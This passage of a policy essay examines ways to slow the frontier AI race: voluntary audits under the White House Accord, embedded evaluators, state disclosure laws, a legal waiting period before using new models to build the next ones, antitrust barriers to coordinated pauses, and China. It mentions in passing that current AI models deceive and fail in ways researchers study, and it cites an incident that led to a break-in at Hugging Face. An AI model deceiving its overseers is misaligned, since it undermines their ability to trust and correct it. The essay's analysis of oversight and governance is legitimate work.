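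In that essay Amodei also explains why he did not support a pause in 2023. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Current models give researchers real failures to study. On this view, the value of a delay depends on how developers use it, and a company that only saved up improvements for later release would not improve safety.

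### Audits under the White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

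An audit makes it more likely that outsiders will learn of a company's carelessness, but it does not remove the reward for speed. Suppose a company can earn an extra $300 million by skipping a month of testing, as long as its rivals don't skip theirs. An honest auditor might report the missing tests, but the company keeps the $300 million unless the report drives away customers, leads to a lawsuit or prompts a regulator to act. This fits Gan's finding that the Accord can reduce risk without slowing the race. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will face the same pressure to be lenient as Chile's competing car inspectors.

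Amodei's first essay proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same continuing access as employees. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that the Accord encourages similar steps at other companies. An embedded evaluator could notice a secret change in the pace of development within days, possibly months before an annual auditor would.

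Early detection helps rivals only if they hear about it. In June the White House ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and kept it confidential. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, the advocacy group ARI asked President Trump to publish the framework. The government may learn from a secret review that a company is being careful, but the company's competitors get no reason to slow down.

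### Common standards

Companies could go further by setting up an industry body to write shared safety standards, which would be one way to carry out the second step in Amodei's first essay. Each developer now decides for itself which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards are sufficient, so rivals can all claim to be careful while taking quite different precautions.

Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals, but the promise requires evidence about those rivals. Evaluators who applied the same standard at every company could supply that evidence. Constantin reports that Anthropic recently said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If this is the threshold for "highly capable" models in Anthropic's safety policy, the lack of evidence about rivals may now be the main thing keeping the promise from taking effect.

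In a body run by the industry, the least careful member could block a stricter standard if every member had to consent, and could leave if not. Outside pressure would have to make leaving expensive. For example, insurers could charge non-members more, or courts could treat the standard as the minimum of reasonable care.

### State laws

Developers cannot withdraw from a law as they can from a voluntary commitment. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California has required published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections since January 2026. Illinois has passed a similar law, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises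 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

These laws are common rules because they bind every large developer, including those that have signed no agreement. If every developer complies, a company that publishes its incident reports no longer risks looking worse than rivals that hide theirs. The lawmakers who sponsored state AI safety laws present the race as a reason for them, writing in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that protecting the public has become more urgent as companies compete to build more powerful systems.

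But the laws regulate disclosure much more than speed, and the penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in less than a day. Even if skipping the month of tests in the earlier example broke the law, the company would still be $299 million better off after paying the maximum fine for a first violation. The larger deterrent is probably that published frameworks and incident reports give customers, investors and injured people's lawyers evidence to use against a careless company.

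Amodei wants Congress to add federal rules without stopping states from going further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's overall strategy, agrees with both points. Without these two conditions, a weak federal law could lower standards by replacing stricter state laws and giving companies a defence in court.

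### A limit on speed

Amodei's second essay lists five principles. The one aimed most directly at the race is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it for research on the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it.

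A simplified example shows when such a wait matters. Suppose a company has built a new model but must keep using its old one for research until the wait ends. Developing the next model would take six months with the old model's help, and less with the new one's. The table shows how long each generation would take.

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
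| **Twice as fast** | 3 months | 3.2 months | 4.5 months |
| **Ten times as fast** | 0.6 months | 1.0 months | 3.3 months |

If AI helps only moderately with research, a 14-day wait adds about a week to each generation. If AI becomes so good at research that a generation would otherwise take 18 days, a 90-day wait makes it take more than three months. The rule therefore has the greatest effect in the situation that worries Amodei most, when systems could improve faster than people can understand them.

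Unlike audits, a legally required wait would also change the incentive to use a new model immediately, because every company would have to wait and none could overtake the others by starting early. A company that waits voluntarily loses as much research and also risks falling behind its competitors. This may be why Anthropic's own wait is at most a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require.

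Verifying that a company had observed the wait would be harder than writing the rule. Large training runs need so much computing power that they are difficult to hide from someone inside the company, but checking which model helped a researcher design an experiment would require detailed records of how staff use each system. A company might also delay declaring a model finished while using an early version for research. The law would need to define when training ends, and evaluators would need access to usage records to enforce it.

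### Whether companies may agree to pause

Competition law is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together, and few models of the race include it. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, a standard example being an agreement between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell their products.

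The legal risk depends on how companies organise the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The table shows the legal risk of each version, according to Felstead's analysis.

| What makes companies pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| **Public pressure on each company** | Low, because there is no agreement |
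| **An agreement between the companies** | High, because a court may see it as a limit on output |
| **Separate contracts with a shared auditor** | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| **A legal duty to test and pause** | Little or none |

Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause effective, but a court would also use them as evidence of an illegal agreement. The legally safest pause for companies is therefore the one that does least to solve the collective action problem. Even Anthropic's public offer to pause if others do could create legal risk, since a rival that accepted it might be entering into an agreement.

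AI companies that agreed to slow down together could not count on a court accepting safety as a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could reply that their case is different from a dispute about the quality of a service, because the harm from a catastrophe would fall largely on people outside the market. To test that argument in court, they would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the proven loss. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government had promised not to, so a president's approval would not fully protect the companies.

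By the same reasoning, an agreement to hire auditors should be legally safer than an agreement to pause, because it leaves each company free to develop and sell what it likes. This may help explain why the Accord includes audits. Felstead suggests that federal agencies could issue guidance on safety agreements, but the clearest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because a company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with other companies.

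### Who gains from a slowdown

The engineers' case also shows why courts are suspicious. Companies have often called for safety rules that also kept competitors out, and critics suspect the leading AI companies of doing the same. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*, some dismissed the June proposal as cover for Anthropic's stock market listing.

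The suspicion is reasonable for some rules. A complete halt would freeze the ranking of companies and let the leaders keep selling the best models. Audits cost small companies proportionally more. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Willison reports that Amodei has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers. Distillation is a cheap way for followers to catch up, so restricting it would protect the leaders whether or not it improved safety.

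Other rules burden the leaders more. New York's revenue threshold exempts start-ups. If the speed limit applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own wait does, a follower could keep using its best model while the leader waited. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to propose such a limit.

Anthropic's conduct since its listing is also hard to explain as an attempt to sell shares, because the company announced its longest delay after the shares were already trading. But the share price rose on the news, so the company may not have expected the delay to hurt it much. Its motives matter less for rules that outsiders can judge by whom they would burden and whether an independent body would enforce them.

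Amodei argues that Anthropic can best raise its rivals' safety standards when it leads, but he concedes that leading also speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example then encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and that even Anthropic's standards are far from adequate. If he is right about the standards, the whole industry could adopt them and still not be safe enough.

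### Developers outside the rules

A slowdown may also fail because some developers never join it. Anthropic cited this worry when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones that anyone can download and run, to match the hacking abilities of its own models soon. Pachocki wants smarter models to defend against such systems, but says this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

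A short delay can be useful even if developers well behind the frontier don't take part. If the nearest outsider is six months behind, the leaders can spend six weeks on safety and still keep most of their lead. While they pause training of larger models, they could also use existing ones to find and fix security flaws. Amodei says Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The argument is weaker for a slowdown of a year or two, which would give most outsiders time to catch up unless the rules applied to them too.

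China is the hardest country to include in a joint slowdown because American law can't bind its developers directly. Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor and former adviser to Meta, doubts that a pause would work for Chinese companies or open models. According to The Executive Brief, he told Business Insider that a narrower agreement might be possible, such as one that slows the release of models to consumers but not their development. Such an agreement would be easier to check because releases are public, but it wouldn't prevent accidents inside a company, such as the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

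Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can preserve its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. How long the lead would last with such precautions depends on how much AI speeds up research. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait adds 1.5 months to each generation when the new model doubles the speed of research, and 2.7 months when it makes research ten times as fast. If a Chinese rival did not wait but otherwise kept the same pace, a nine-month American lead would last for six generations in the first case and about three in the second. Chip controls could extend the lead by slowing the rival, but Chinese officials and writers already cite them as a reason for distrust.

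For this reason, Amodei's plan ends with an attempt to coordinate with China, although he expects compliance to be hard to verify. The White House has taken a small step by agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each government can use it to warn the other about an accident, but not to check how fast the other's developers are moving.
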